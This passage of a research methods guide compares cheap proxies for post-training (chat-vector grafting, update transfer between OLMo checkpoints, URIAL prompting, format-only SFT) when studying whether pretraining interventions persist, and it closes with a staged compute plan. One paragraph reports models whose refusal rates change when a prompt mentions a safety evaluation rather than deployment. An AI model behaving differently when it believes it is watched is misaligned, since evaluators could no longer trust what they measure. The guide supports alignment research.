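Researchers first used this sum to avoid repeating post-training in a new language. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, subtracted the weights of the Llama 2 base model from those of its chat version, then added the result to a copy of the base model with further pretraining on Traditional Chinese. Grafting moves the pretraining update to the tuned model, and a chat vector moves the tuning update to the pretrained one, but the final weights are the same:

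$$\theta_{\text{Chinese}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) = \theta_{\text{chat}} + (\theta_{\text{Chinese}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

GPT-4 rated the combined model's replies at 7.03 out of 10, compared with 6.13 for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese examples. But with a chat vector added, another Chinese model answered only 21% of safety questions in Chinese. Halving the chat vector restored the Chinese replies but lowered the quality score from 7.07 to 4.61. The added tuning had partly hidden a basic effect of pretraining, the language in which the model replies.

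Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, used the method to add the post-training update from Llama 3 to the newer Llama 3.1 base model. The resulting 70-billion-parameter model achieved about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 assistant's average performance. On the MATH problems, however, it scored 49.8%, almost the same as the old Llama 3 assistant (50.0%) and well below the new one (66.2%). Llama 3.1 had also received more thorough post-training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base model. Still, it suggests that a transferred update can keep a model's scores close to those of the model the update came from, which would make two branches look more alike than they are.

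Later methods also move updates in the same direction as grafting. *GIFT* (2026) describes one of them, Shadow-FT, which learns a task on the base model and transfers the update to the tuned version. Shadow-FT is meant to add a skill without disrupting the assistant, so good results with it are weak evidence about how tuning would affect a pretraining intervention.

### When no tuned sibling exists

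A model pretrained from scratch has no related tuned model to receive a graft. A group can make one by tuning its control, but this helps only with branches that split from the control late in training. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, those would include the continued-pretraining variants, which started from the control's finished base model, but not the branches trained on synthetic documents throughout pretraining.

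A weight's effect depends on the rest of its network. Two separately trained networks can learn similar functions with their internal units in a different order, so adding an update from one to the other changes the wrong connections. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) presents a way to reorder one model's units to match another's before transferring an update. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) and *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) present other approaches. These methods add another approximation, which a group would have to test before trusting a small difference between branches.

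Even checkpoints from one pretraining run can be too far apart. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tuned five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on 220,000 mathematics examples from Tulu 3 and exchanged the updates. The last checkpoint, from the end of midtraining, gave these GSM8K scores:

| Update added to the last checkpoint | GSM8K |
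|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| Its own, from direct tuning | 75.5% |
| From halfway through midtraining | 77.1% |
| From the end of pretraining, before midtraining | 70.3% |
| From early pretraining | 19.6% |

Transfer in the opposite direction was worse. The update from the end of midtraining did not improve the checkpoint just before midtraining, which scored 24.0% with it and 24.4% without it. Tuning that checkpoint directly raised its score to 60.4%. The researchers conclude that transfer works best between linearly connected models, meaning that models on the straight line between their weights still perform well. A group can check this by averaging the weights of its branch and control and measuring the loss. If the averaged model's loss is much higher than that of either original, grafting is unsafe.

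Real tuning can also start from a borrowed update. In the same experiments, models that started this way usually learned faster and finished with higher scores. This could save compute in a pilot, but it is less suitable for the main comparison because the borrowed update comes from a model with different pretraining.

### Prompting the base model with example conversations

A base model can answer like an assistant if its prompt begins with a few example conversations. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduces URIAL, a prompt containing a set of rules and three questions with carefully written answers. It also compares Llama 2 7B with its chat version. In the chat model's replies, 77.7% of tokens were also the base model's most likely next token. The largest differences were mostly in style and safety wording, such as "However", "sorry" and "cannot".

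This is encouraging for tests of knowledge, but less so for tests of refusal, because refusal wording is among the things tuning changes most. URIAL's example answers also include safety disclaimers, so the prompt makes cautious answers more likely from every branch.

Prompting also works poorly in longer conversations. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10. The Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 6.95 on the first turn and 5.31 on the second, while the official tuned model scored 8.27 and 7.73. Adding more examples stopped helping after 10 to 30. Sampling settings mattered almost as much as the examples. With greedy decoding and a repetition penalty, a Mistral base model scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL.

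A prompted base model can even show an effect in the opposite direction from the tuned model. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model with its tuned version on the same 20 requests. The base model refused about 11 percentage points less often when the prompt mentioned an internal safety evaluation than when it mentioned deployment, while the tuned model refused more often when the prompt mentioned the evaluation. Twenty requests are too few for a precise estimate, but groups studying how models behave under evaluation should not rely on prompted base models.

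### SFT that teaches only the format

A very small SFT run gives each branch a conversational format with little other training. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that such a run needs little information. They trained Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B on 1,030 replies without the instructions that prompted them. These models won 43% and 44% of comparisons with versions trained on both instructions and replies, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned models won 2% and 5%.

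The base models had apparently learned during pretraining to match replies to instructions. Llama 2 7B gave the correct reply a higher probability than a reply to a different instruction in 80% of comparisons, slightly more often than its tuned version did. SFT mainly had to make assistant-like replies more likely than other kinds of text.

Narrow data can also work, though less reliably. After training only on school mathematics, OLMo 7B won 30% of comparisons on general instructions, and after training only on recipes it won 21.5%. Chess games hardly helped. For a study of refusals or values, about a thousand mathematics or recipe examples are a good choice because they teach the format without demonstrating the behaviour being studied. The group should still search these examples for refusals and opinions, and confirm that small branches answer general questions after training on them.

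Format-only SFT serves the same purpose as the format-only reinforcement learning in Anthropic's reward-hacking study. It shows whether a difference between base models appears in conversation. It doesn't test whether training on two million examples of assistant behaviour would overwhelm that difference, or whether branches that look alike would diverge under DPO.

### A staged plan for a limited budget

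1. **Screen every branch.** Test the base models with multiple-choice questions, then give each one a format-only SFT run with three seeds. Add grafts if the branches split from a control that has a tuned version. Keep any branch with a clear difference from the control on either of the first two tests, and don't reject one because of a weak graft alone.
2. **Run one full recipe on the survivors and the control.** Use five tuning seeds and save every stage. Include one rejected branch as well. If it separates from the control during tuning, the screen is missing real effects and more of the rejected branches need a full run. Finish with a short round of unrelated fine-tuning, as in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*
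3. **Run a second recipe for the main claim.** This needs only the control and the branch that the claim is about. The second recipe should differ where the effect seems most vulnerable, for instance by including direct examples of the behaviour if the first recipe had none. The group should choose it before seeing the first recipe's results.

Screening introduces a bias that the group has to correct. The branches with the largest gaps were selected partly by luck, so their original gaps are probably too large and their retention will look too low. Recalculating the base-model gap on questions not used in the screening removes the luck that came from the questions, but not the luck that came from the pretraining run.

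Each tuning run of a 1.2-billion-parameter model takes about 20 H100-hours. Running two recipes with five seeds each on twelve candidates and a control of that size would take 2,600 hours, not counting reinforcement learning and evaluation. If two candidates survive the screen, running the full recipe on those two, the control and one rejected branch takes 400 hours. The second recipe takes another 200.
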